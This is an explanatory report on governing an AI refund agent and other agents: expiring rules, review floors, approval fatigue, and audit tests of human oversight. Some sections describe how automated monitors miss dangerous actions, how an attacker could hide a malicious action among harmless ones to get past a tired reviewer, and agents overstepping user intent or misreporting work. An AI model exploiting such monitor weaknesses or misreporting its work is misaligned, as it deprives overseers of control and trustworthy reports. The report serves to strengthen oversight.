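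Companies already review other standing permissions in similar ways. Employees who change jobs often keep access to systems they no longer need, so the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires companies to review every user account and its privileges at least once every six months. Typically, a manager receives a list of names and permissions and marks each one to keep or remove. Removing a permission may stop a colleague from working, while keeping it causes the manager no trouble, so managers are tempted to approve the whole list. The default when a manager does not respond also matters a great deal. Microsoft's access-review software, for example, lets a company choose whether to remove or keep the access in that case, and only removal works like a sunset clause.

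Google's phone software uses a simpler test. Since Android 11, released in 2020, it has by default withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as microphone or location access, from apps the owner has not used for a few months. The app has to ask again when the owner next needs the feature. The test takes no judgement and causes little disruption, because nobody was using the permission.

A refund desk could likewise retire any rule that has not determined the outcome of a request in six months. This would leave fewer combinations of rules for people to check and stop a forgotten rule from suddenly applying to a new kind of request. It would not retire the scan rule, which was used more often after the lockers arrived.

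Clinical laboratories have rules more like the refund desk's. Their software releases many test results unread if the result is within set limits, the instrument reports no fault, and the value has not changed too much since the patient's last test. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has required them to validate these rules before use and retest them at least yearly and after any change that could affect the logic. Staff run cases with known answers through the software and check that the results match.

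This combines a date with a response to change, but it mainly tests whether the software still follows the rule. The refund company's scan rule would pass such a test because the agent still pays whenever a record shows a scan. A refund rule also needs a test of whether its decisions are right.

### Expiring authority for AI agents

Many approvals that people give AI agents never expire. In Claude Code, standing approvals for shell commands are permanent within a project, while those for file edits end with the session, according to Anthropic.

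Several proposals from 2026 would limit all such authority. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes a design for agents that run on a schedule. The owner grants a standing delegation with a fixed expiry date, but the agent cannot act on it directly. Before each run, the system uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission under the policy then in force. A refund agent would follow a changed policy from the next morning's run, without anyone having to approve the agent again. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published results.

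*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that gives a coding agent temporary access for one part of a task and removes it when that part is finished. In controlled tests, agents completed as many tasks under this system as under one that left the access in place. The system that removed access blocked all ten later attempts to use it, while the other allowed all ten. Tomašev and colleagues would also end access to sensitive systems when the task ends, but let agents keep standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. Most refund decisions are routine and easy to reverse, so they need renewal dates more than they need permissions that last a few minutes.

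Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, offers the most detailed scheme. Every permission to operate an AI system has a named authoriser, an expiry date and a list of conditions that would end it early, and "an expired authorization is no authorization". The evidence behind the permission can also expire, and the permission cannot outlast it. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the things it depends on, such as the model, a tool or a workflow. When one of them changes, the response depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component:

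| How much the evidence relies on it | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer valid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

At the refund desk, the evidence for the scan rule depended critically on employees doing the scanning. The lockers were a major change to that workflow, so the evidence would have become invalid the day they opened, but only if someone had listed the dependency. When a record lists no dependencies at all, Srivastava requires a retest after any change above the smallest size, but a record that lists the wrong ones gets no such protection. The scheme also doesn't account for small changes that add up, which is a good reason to keep an expiry date as well.

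Srivastava uses an invented refund agent as an example but has not tested whether the method improves decisions. The suggested maximum terms of 90, 180 and 365 days, depending on risk, are illustrative.

### Expiry by date, by use or by change

An expiry date is the easiest limit to enforce, because nobody has to notice that conditions have changed. But a rule that starts causing errors stays in force until that date. The lockers caused 50 extra wrong refunds a month under the scan rule. If such a change comes at a random point in a one-year term, the next renewal is six months away on average, and the company makes 300 extra wrong refunds before then. With a three-month term, it makes 75.

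Shorter terms cost more work, and a simple calculation shows how to balance the two. Suppose one renewal costs c, harmful changes happen λ times a month, and each does damage worth h a month until the next renewal. With a term of T months, the average monthly cost is

c/T + λhT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2c / λh)

Say a renewal takes two hours and costs €60, and a harmful change happens once every five years, so λ is 1/60 a month. For the scan rule, 50 extra wrong refunds a month at €30 each make h €1,500, and the best term is just over two months. For a small rule where a harmful change would cause one extra wrong refund a month, the best term is about 15 months. The formula assumes that every renewal finds the problem, and the rate of harmful changes is a guess. But the formula takes a square root, so a guess that is four times too high or too low only halves or doubles the term.

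A limit on uses works better than an expiry date when the danger is that a rule will be used more often. The record for the missing-parcel rule lists about 160 expected claims a month. If the rule expires after 1,920 uses, it lasts a year at that rate, but only six months if customers learn that the company always pays and the number of claims doubles. A limit on uses does little for a rule that decides 14 requests a month, because the rule would take almost two years to reach a limit of 300.

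Expiry after a change in the world is the fastest kind, provided that someone connects the change to the rule. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats an agent's authority as a contract whose conditions the system checks whenever the agent acts. For example, an employee could let an agent read her email only while it operates inside the company's network. Software can check that condition by itself, but it can't detect that a courier has started scanning parcels at the depot. To catch changes like that, the company needs to send the list of assumptions it recorded when it adopted the rule to the people who would hear of a change first, such as the warehouse manager and whoever negotiates with couriers.

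Each of the three limits catches cases the others miss, so a rule can have all three and expire at whichever comes first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to renew permissions too often get tired and start giving broad approvals that the system saves. If renewals at the refund desk become a nuisance, reviewers will probably write fewer, broader rules.

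### What happens when a rule lapses

When a refund rule lapses, a person should decide the requests it used to cover. The agent should not start refusing them, since the lapse is not evidence about whether a refund is due. Rules that protect customers should stay in force until someone deliberately removes them, though the company can review them on the same schedule. For example, if a rule sends every accusation of fraud to a reviewer, the passing of its expiry date must not allow the agent to decide those cases alone.

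If the missing-parcel rule expires but a broader rule covers the same claims, the agent will keep clearing them and nobody will notice the lapse. The system should keep the expired rule's conditions and send every matching request to a reviewer, even if another rule covers it.

The amount of work that comes back when a rule expires varies widely. A typical rule decides 14 requests a month, which take a little over an hour at five minutes each, so it can simply expire. The scan rule decides 990 requests a month, which would take more than 80 hours. State governments have the same problem with agencies that people rely on. In Colorado, an agency whose term ends without renewal gets a year to wind up its work, while an advisory committee ends immediately, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*. In 2025, Texas legislators abolished the state's Lottery Commission by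 declining to pass a renewal bill, but another department took over the lottery.

The refund company could allow its largest rules a 30-day wind-down, during which reviewers decide a random tenth of the matching requests before the agent acts. For the scan rule, this means reviewing 99 requests, which takes about eight hours. The reviews give the company fresh evidence for a late renewal. If nobody has renewed the rule after 30 days, it stops and can't be extended again. A rule that sampling has already shown to be harmful should get no wind-down.

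Some requests will be half finished when a rule expires. Besides warning about tired users, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a permission may expire mid-task and force someone to renew it without knowing what it was for. A reviewer who takes over a half-finished refund should therefore get the whole file, including any steps the agent has already taken.

### Who renews a rule, and on what evidence

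In Texas, several parties help decide whether to renew an agency. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), the agency first evaluates itself in writing. The commission's staff then do their own research, using criteria set in law, invite confidential comments from the public, and publish a report. The commission holds hearings and makes recommendations, and the legislature decides.

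A refund desk needs much less, but it can still keep the roles separate. A reviewer who did not propose the rule checks how it has been working and recommends renewing it, changing it or letting it lapse. Someone whose own queue is not affected then makes the decision, as when the rule was adopted. Where the possible harm is serious, Srivastava similarly asks that the person who approves the system be neither its owner nor its evaluator.

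The 160 rulings that justified the missing-parcel rule in month 1 can't justify renewing it in month 13, because they all predate the rule. For a renewal, reviewers should decide a sample of the past year's requests blind, as in ordinary sampling. Someone should also check each recorded assumption with a person who knows whether it is true. For the scan rule, that means asking warehouse staff, "Who scans the parcels?" Asking takes two minutes and would have exposed the problem.

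As with any sample, the company should decide beforehand what result it needs. In Srivastava's invented example, the company requires that fewer than 10% of refunds above the agent's limit get through when testers force the agent to attempt them. None got through in 25 attempts, but the true rate could still have been as high as 13.7%, so the test didn't show that the requirement was met. After the company in the example added an independent check, none got through in 60 attempts, which lowered the upper limit to 6% and met the requirement. Without a target, most people would have accepted the first result because it contained no failures.

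The refund desk has 200 targeted checks a month in its sampling plan. If it spreads them evenly over 12 renewals, each rule gets about 17. Even if all 17 find no errors, up to 16% of the rule's decisions could be wrong (at 95% confidence). For a rule that decides 14 requests a month, that is about two wrong decisions, which the company may accept when each costs €30. For the missing-parcel rule, it is 26 wrong decisions a month. That rule should get 59 checks, which would lower the limit to 5%, or eight wrong decisions a month, if they find no errors. The smallest rules should get fewer than 17.

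### Twelve renewals a month

With 140 rules on a one-year term, about 12 come up for renewal each month. If it takes 20 minutes to read a rule, check its assumptions and write down the decision, renewals take four hours a month on top of the sampling. Some assumptions will take longer to check, but a company that saves reviewers from nearly 2,000 requests a month has time for this.

If all 140 rules expired on the same day, reviewing them would take 47 hours even without the sampling. Letting them lapse would send all 1,980 requests a month back to four people. No manager would allow that, so somebody would renew the whole list at once. Spreading out the expiry dates makes it practical to let any one rule lapse. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) describes how Colorado already staggered its reviews under the 1976 law. Texas has 134 agencies and other bodies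 on its schedule but reviews only about 22 every two years.

A company tends to adopt many rules in its first few months. To keep them from all expiring at once, it can vary their first terms from six to 18 months. However, rules that can apply to the same request should come up for review together, just as McMurtry says a sunset timetable should ideally group related programmes. Someone who reviews the missing-parcel rule, the split-shipment rule and the rule on same-day claims in one sitting has a chance of noticing that, under the three combined, the company pays €180 for parcels that arrived, which someone who reviews them in March, July and November would probably miss.

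Shorter terms for risky rules add to the load. If the 20 busiest rules come up every three months and the other 120 once a year, the company has 200 renewals a year, or about 17 a month. New rules add more. If a desk can carry out r careful renewals a month and the average term is T months, it can maintain r × T rules. At 12 renewals a month and a one-year term, the limit is 144 rules. Beyond that, the company has to drop an old rule for each new one, hire more people, or review its rules less carefully. Without expiry dates, a company can keep adding rules without facing this choice.

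### Disruption, lost certainty and rubber stamps

Expiry dates cause some disruption even when they work. A sound rule may lapse because someone was on holiday, and a customer who would have had a refund within minutes then waits a day or two. Reminders a month ahead and a named deputy prevent most of these lapses, and the rest are acceptable when the delay does little harm. Where a delay could hurt someone, as with urgent medical results, a missed renewal should alert a senior person while the rule stays in force for a short, fixed period.

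Expiry dates also create some uncertainty, because staff may not know which rules will apply next month, and customers with the same complaint may get different answers before and after a rule lapses. The company can limit this by putting its promises to customers in a published refund policy that does not expire when an internal rule does. A lapse then changes who applies the policy, but not what customers are entitled to. Reviewers may still decide some requests differently from the agent, which is unfair to some customers but also shows the company that its reviewers no longer agree with the rule.

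People can also use renewals to slip in other changes. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that wants smaller government, complains that special interests use Texas renewal bills to expand government, because legislators treat these bills as must-pass. At the refund desk, someone might renew the €50 limit and raise it to €80 on the same form. The company should treat any widening of a rule as a new rule and run all the checks it requires before adopting one.

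Rubber-stamping is the most serious objection, because a careless renewal makes an old rule look recently checked. But a high renewal rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If 98% of rules are sound, all 12 rules that come up for review in a month will be sound 78% of the time. A careful reviewer would then renew every rule in most months and find only two or three bad ones a year.

The company therefore has to look at how people renew rules. The Archbridge Institute recommends requiring an active decision to renew a rule, with no automatic extensions. At the refund desk, staff should not be able to renew several rules at once, or to renew any rule without writing an answer for each assumption. A colleague can check an answer like "The warehouse manager confirmed on 3 May that employees scan every return", but not "still valid". The company can also occasionally include a retired rule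 with a known fault in the monthly batch, without letting it take effect, to see whether anyone objects.

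## Choosing how much human review to keep

Sampling, seeded cases, practice and renewals all take reviewers' time and in many months turn up little, so a company has to decide how much of this work to keep paying for. It can set a review floor, which is a minimum amount of human review that it keeps however low the escalation rate falls. Some of the best recent evidence on AI agents seems to count against having one.

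### The case for letting escalations fall

People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic published an experiment on this in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for most plans. Auto mode automatically checks an agent's actions. For the experiment, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the vendor recorded whether each tester did so.

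The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout. Combining the two would hardly have helped, because the testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed. Together they would have blocked 943, or just under 90%.

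The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them careless. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt, part of the decline came from who was still answering rather than from fatigue. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify a decision about it. In an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check did worse, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Both articles advise people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

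Signs of fatigue also appear in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Better agents might explain some of this, but the rise tracked reviewers' experience rather than calendar time, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

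Too many prompts can also lead people to switch off approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the agent was acting on automatic approval. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simple model to show how more escalation can make a system less safe. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

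r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C, the reviewer catches everything. Each further request then lowers the chance by two percentage points, until the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five. With a capacity of 25, this happens at 65 requests. In a simulation with 125 test actions and that capacity, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the system escalated everything, and 42% when it escalated 64% of all actions, which was the safest rate. With a capacity of 50, the safest rate was 72%.

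An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the system escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions got the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When the system escalated only 26%, the reviewer caught the malicious action every time. These results depend on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The test actions were also unusually hard, so the exact position of the peak matters less than the fact that it falls below full escalation.

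There is a little direct evidence that choosing which cases to review helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one comparison in which escalating selected cases raised detection of covert misbehaviour by about 15% over reviewing everything, with the same false alarm rate. Review also takes time and money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. At the refund desk, a customer whose parcel never arrived gets the money within minutes if nobody has to review the claim.

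### Too many requests and too few

All of this supports taking routine cases away from tired reviewers. It applies much less to the refund desk in month 18, where each reviewer gets about one escalation a week. If people miss a dangerous command after 50 prompts, we can't infer much about how they would handle the fifth request of the month.

The capacity model even supports giving these reviewers more work. A reviewer with room for 25 requests who receives five could take another 20 without losing attention, and each would be another chance to catch a mistake. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, however long ago their last case was, so it leaves out the knowledge and skill that people lose when they see almost nothing. With 300 sampled requests, 20 escalations and 20 seeded cases a month, each reviewer would decide 85, or about four a working day, which is far from the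 conditions in Anthropic's experiment.

The experiment also measured how well the check recognised commands that people had already classed as dangerous. It did not measure whether the check's standards for danger were complete or up to date, and applying the same standards again can't show that. For example, an AI model that checked the refund company's scanned returns against the scan rule would pass all 59 parcels that were empty or contained the wrong item.

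To correct a fault in an automated check, someone has to examine the cases themselves and decide what the new rule should be. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's check by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and reporting which ones got through. Anthropic then gave the check more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

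### What an AI reviewer can take over

An AI reviewer can read every cleared request without tiring, but it is less clear whether it can tell that a rule has become outdated or should never have existed. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested a similar question in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. They studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project, which resemble standing rules. They collected 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about 446 proposed changes to such files. Three AI coding agents then reviewed the same changes with access to the whole project.

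The best of the three agents raised 3.9% of the concerns, the worst raised 1.3%, and all three together raised 6.9%. Each found four or five of the 69 outdated statements and at most five of the 98 cases where a person had questioned whether a rule or file should exist. When one file referred to a folder that did not exist, a human reviewer objected, but an agent praised the file's folder structure. In several cases the agents followed the instructions they were supposed to be checking, because they had loaded the file as their own instructions.

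The test was strict, since an agent got no credit for a useful point that no person had made. The agents also used their standard review functions and ran on older models. A current model told to look specifically for outdated rules would probably do better. People were not dependable either, as 71.9% of the 2,870 changes in the wider study got no substantive review from anyone. Still, the results are a good reason not to let an AI reviewer decide alone which rules to renew.

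A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checks each miss 11% of problems independently, both miss the same problem about 1.2% of the time. If they miss exactly the same problems, the figure stays at 11%. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that the component overseeing an agent can run on a different model. In Anthropic's experiment, even human testers and the automated check tended to miss the same things. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed.

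Blycha and colleagues also propose limits on an overseeing AI that learns from a responsible person's past decisions. It may refuse an action, narrow the agent's authority or ask for another approval, but it can never widen that authority by itself. A refund company could adopt the same rule, letting the AI reviewer hold a payment or send a request to a person but not cancel an escalation. The company would also need to limit holds, because a reviewer that held too many payments would keep honest customers waiting.

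With such limits, an AI reviewer could take over the first reading of every cleared request. People would sample the requests it passes, investigate the ones it flags, and judge whether the rules make sense.

### Oversight that changes form

People can approve fewer of an AI agent's actions without overseeing it less. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

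There are other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so part of the change may reflect people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users who don't interrupt may be following closely or may be away from the screen. As The Decoder notes, even experienced users let over 90% of steps proceed without intervening.

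A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. An AI model judged both expertise and success, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that people who direct an agent instead of approving its steps still need to understand the work.

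Data & Society (2026), a research institute, lists four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of what the system can do, enough observation of its actions, meaningful control, and timely intervention. A programmer who has turned off the prompts can still have all four, since the agent's work appears on the screen and pressing one key stops it. A refund reviewer in month 18 can change the rules but sees none of the cleared requests, so has no occasion to interrupt. Anthropic warns that the shift may be slower or take another form where checking work takes as much expertise as doing it, as it does with refunds.

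The refund company therefore has to give its reviewers something to observe. Anthropic argues against laws that would require people to approve every action, and says the test should be whether people can monitor effectively and intervene. A review floor is compatible with that position because most of the review happens after the agent has acted.

### A floor of 72 hours a month

For the refund desk, the monthly floor might look like this:

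| Work | Number | Time each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled cleared requests | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 |
| Escalated requests | 20 | 20 minutes | 7 |
| Rule renewals | 12 | 1 hour | 12 |
| Seeded cases | 20 | 10 minutes | 3 |
| Total | | | 72 |

In month 1, reviewing the 2,000 escalations took about 667 hours at 20 minutes each. The floor takes about 11% of that time, so the company still saves nearly 600 hours a month. Each of the four reviewers spends 18 hours a month on review instead of 167, which was practically a full-time job.

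These times allow for phone calls to customers and for assumptions that take longer to check. A budget of ten minutes per escalation will be too small in the first difficult month. The total rises to about 82 hours if reviewers also decide 100 ordinary requests by hand to stay in practice and the seeded cases include ten sound decisions as decoys.

The floor also keeps people available for emergencies. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident at an AI company that sets off 5,000 warnings. If people could read only about 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. At the refund desk, suspending the scan rule would bring back more than 80 hours of work a month. Four reviewers who had stayed in practice could do that in half a week. A company with only one part-time reviewer could not, and might leave a bad rule running because it had no one to handle the cases instead.

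### Stakes, reversibility and the pace of change

A rough calculation shows when a floor pays for itself. Its monthly benefit is about

λ × h × t

where λ is the number of harmful changes a month, h is the lasting damage each one does per month, and t is how many months sooner the floor brings it to light.

The company must decide its escalated requests anyway, so the floor adds about 65 hours of work, which costs €1,960 at €30 an hour. Suppose each of the 140 rules goes wrong once in five years. When the scan rule goes wrong, it causes 50 extra wrong refunds a month, while any other rule causes one. Each wrong refund costs €30. If the floor lets the company find each problem 18 months sooner, it saves about €1,700 a month.

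If a company counts only mistaken payments, the full floor does not quite pay for itself, and the company could reasonably halve the sample. But if one wrong decision in ten also drives away a customer worth €300, the benefit doubles to €3,400. All these inputs are guesses, so a company should replace them with its own figures and see whether the answer changes.

Higher stakes raise h, so in the same calculation, decisions that cost €3,000 when they go wrong would justify a far larger floor. Reversibility matters because h includes only the damage that the company can't undo. The refund company can cancel a payment for 14 days, but this helps only if a reviewer sees the request within that time. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as a queue and counts review as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time available to reverse the action.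 The wait grows sharply as reviewers get close to being fully occupied, and in month 1 the refund reviewers were busy about 96% of the time.

If nobody can review an action in time, *SARC* requires the system to deny it. Denial is sensible when the action would delete a database, but the system should put a refund on hold and tell the customer about the delay, because refusing it would be unfair to honest customers.

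Sampling comes too late for irreversible actions, so a person has to approve them beforehand. This need not create many prompts. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agent actions through its public API appeared irreversible, though an AI model made that estimate. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, which would help people focus on the irreversible ones.

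The pace of change affects λ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. A good record is weaker evidence after conditions change, so the company should be ready to raise the floor again. It might double the sample for three months after it changes courier, installs lockers or upgrades the agent's model. It might reduce the sample after a year with few missed cases and no important changes.

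Different kinds of work therefore call for very different floors:

| Decision | What matters most | Reasonable floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting an employee's email into folders | The employee sees mistakes and can fix them | None |
| Refunding orders under €50 | Mistakes are cheap, but customers and couriers change | A monthly sample, with regular renewals |
| Refusing an insurance claim | A wrong refusal is costly, and the customer may never appeal | A person decides every refusal, and reviewers sample the payments |
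| Permanently deleting a customer's records | Nobody can undo a mistake | A person approves every deletion |

A floor also wastes money when the company already learns the right answer every time. If warehouse staff opened every returned parcel and recorded the contents, reviewers would have little reason to sample scanned returns, though someone would still have to look at the results. *Oversight Has a Capacity* similarly advises that, when the right answer eventually becomes known, a company should measure both people and the system against it and use whichever predicts better.

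Small operations may not need a floor either. At the original escalation rate of 20%, a shop with 500 refund requests a month would escalate about 100, which would take 33 hours to review. Meeting the 72-hour floor would take more than twice as long as the review it was meant to replace. That shop should adopt fewer rules and keep deciding its difficult requests by hand.

### Why companies cut the floor

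A minimum level of human review is easy to cut because it costs the same every month and seldom produces results a manager can point to. If the rules are good, reviewers may spend 50 hours on sampled requests and find one mistake worth €30. Review can also be cut when it finds many mistakes. U.S. Bank stopped its tests after they showed how much the bank was missing.

Automation targets make the problem worse, because a manager whose bonus depends on meeting one has a reason to avoid every escalation, including the useful ones. According to The 5-Minute AI Decision, a newsletter, Docusign aims to have AI resolve 90% of its internal IT requests without a person, and the City of Raleigh reports that 98% of employee requests never reach its staff. These figures come second-hand from a vendor's promotion and don't show that either organisation reviews too little.

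Pistillo and colleagues describe another pressure. As AI speeds up the rest of a process, the steps that people still perform become the bottleneck. If a task takes ten hours and two of those are human review, removing the review saves 20% of the time. Once an agent has cut the other eight hours to half an hour, removing the same review saves 80%. So the temptation to drop human review is greatest when little of it is left. Sampling avoids most of this pressure because nobody waits for it; for example, a customer usually has their refund before a reviewer opens the sampled case.

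### How to protect it

Blycha and colleagues propose making the escalation rate "a governed quantity", set in the same document that grants an agent its authority. If the agent escalates too often, its authority shrinks or its actions need a second approver. Their proposal aims to prevent too many escalations, but a company could use the same mechanism when there are too few.

The lower limit should apply to the number of cases people must decide rather than to the escalation rate, because staff could meet a minimum rate by having the agent escalate trivial requests. At the refund desk, the system could guarantee reviewers 320 real requests a month, with ordinary code making up any shortfall from requests the agent cleared. If the agent escalates 20, the code draws 300. At least 100 should always be drawn at random from everything the agent cleared, even in months with many escalations.

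*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a proportion of decisions for people, to maintain their engagement and skills, and limiting each reviewer's workload. When the workload exceeds this limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Without the limit, a manager could meet the required proportion by giving all 340 cases to one exhausted person.

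The money for the floor on human review should come from a budget that the refund manager does not control, and requests sampled for review should not count against any automation target. Lowering the floor should require a written reason and the same approval as a new standing rule. Any cut should expire after six months unless someone renews it, with the floor returning to its previous level.

The company can also report, alongside the escalation rate of 0.2%, an upper bound on the share of cleared requests that are missed cases. That bound is about 1% after 300 checks that find none. If someone cuts the sample to 50, the bound rises to about 6% in the next report, so managers can see what they lost by saving the 42 hours.

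## Testing whether the remaining oversight works

Managers who report how many cases the agent might be missing are assessing their own department, so an auditor, regulator or board member needs to check from outside whether people really oversee a system that escalates almost nothing. Most of the documents the company offers will not help them do this.

### Evidence that looks the same either way

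In month 18 the refund company can show a complete file on each of its 20 escalated requests, a signed approval for each of its 140 rules, and a queue with nothing overdue. It could show all of this even if its reviewers had no idea what the agent was doing. The files cover only 0.2% of the month's requests, the signatures date from the day of approval, and the queue is short because the rules escalate so few requests.

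Evidence is useful to an auditor only if it is more likely when oversight works than when it is empty. Bayes' rule puts this as

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | oversight works) / P(evidence | oversight is empty)

where the odds are those that oversight works. If nearly every company can show signed approvals, the fraction is about 1, and the signatures leave the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that staff would notice a certain change 80% of the time if oversight works and 5% of the time if it is empty. If they notice it, the odds rise 16-fold. If they don't, the odds fall to about a fifth.

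In some real systems, the people assigned to review decisions reviewed very little. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax and welfare records to recover overpayments. Employees were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because they had volume targets. The paper also calls it a false assumption that automated systems will refer unusual cases to people. A system may not recognise that a case is unusual, so a lack of referrals is weak evidence that no unusual cases arrived.

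IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight and assume it is enough.

Even correct results can mislead if the method behind them is faulty. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report by Passi and Singh (2026), describes a biology lab that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's averages were within the permitted error, but it had used one fly's data for the whole group, and that fly happened to be close to the average. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at how the agent had done the work.

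An auditor should therefore give staff tasks that they could do only if they really oversee the agent. The five tests below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive.

| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a rule chosen at random | A current employee knows what it decides, why it exists and what it assumes | Someone reads out its text, or names a colleague who has left |
| Find the last rule that someone withdrew | A recent withdrawal, with the evidence behind it | None, or only rules that nobody used |
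| Decide fresh cases unaided | Reviewers usually reach the right answer and can give reasons | They guess, or ask what the agent decided |
| Stop the agent and do the work without it | The person on duty can stop it, and staff handle the urgent cases | Nobody knows who may stop it, or all work stops with it |
| Change something in the world | Someone notices, traces it to a rule and has the rule changed | The agent carries on as before |

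### Explaining a rule and finding a withdrawn one

The auditor should pick the rules at random on the spot, so that nobody can prepare, and ask whoever is on duty to explain them. The auditor can then check each explanation against a few requests that the rule decided last month. If staff can explain all ten rules drawn from a total of 140, there could still be up to 35 that nobody can explain (at 95% confidence). The test can therefore reveal widespread ignorance, but it can't rule out a handful of forgotten rules.

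The explanation has to come from a person. An agent can write a plausible explanation for any rule in seconds, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete. A simple explanation can also make people less critical. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easy-to-follow explanation.

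The date when the company last withdrew a rule shows whether anyone acts on bad rules. Even if 98% of the 140 rules are sound, about three are not, so a company that has withdrawn nothing in 18 months has probably not been looking. But a company that expects to be asked for this date could withdraw a trivial rule every quarter, so the auditor should read the evidence behind each withdrawal and check who decided the affected cases afterwards. Renewal records can help with this if the company keeps them.

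How often people disagree with a system is limited evidence of how well they oversee it. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed because the recommendations were good, or they may have accepted whatever the system recommended. More disagreement would not necessarily be better, because people often make decisions worse when they override an algorithm (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*).

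### Deciding fresh cases

For the third test, the auditor takes 20 requests that arrived that morning, before the agent acts on them, and gives them to each reviewer separately. Most should be ordinary. Someone then establishes the facts by phoning customers or opening parcels. A reviewer who gets 18 right could have a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%, so the test can identify a reviewer who is performing very badly but can't rank competent ones.

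The auditor should also check that reviewers can put their decisions into effect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that advisers had the authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so.

Reviewers may also favour their employer. The EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. In a few of the 20 requests, the right answer should therefore cost the company money.

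### Stopping the agent

Passi and Singh argue that effective intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button, for example, doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

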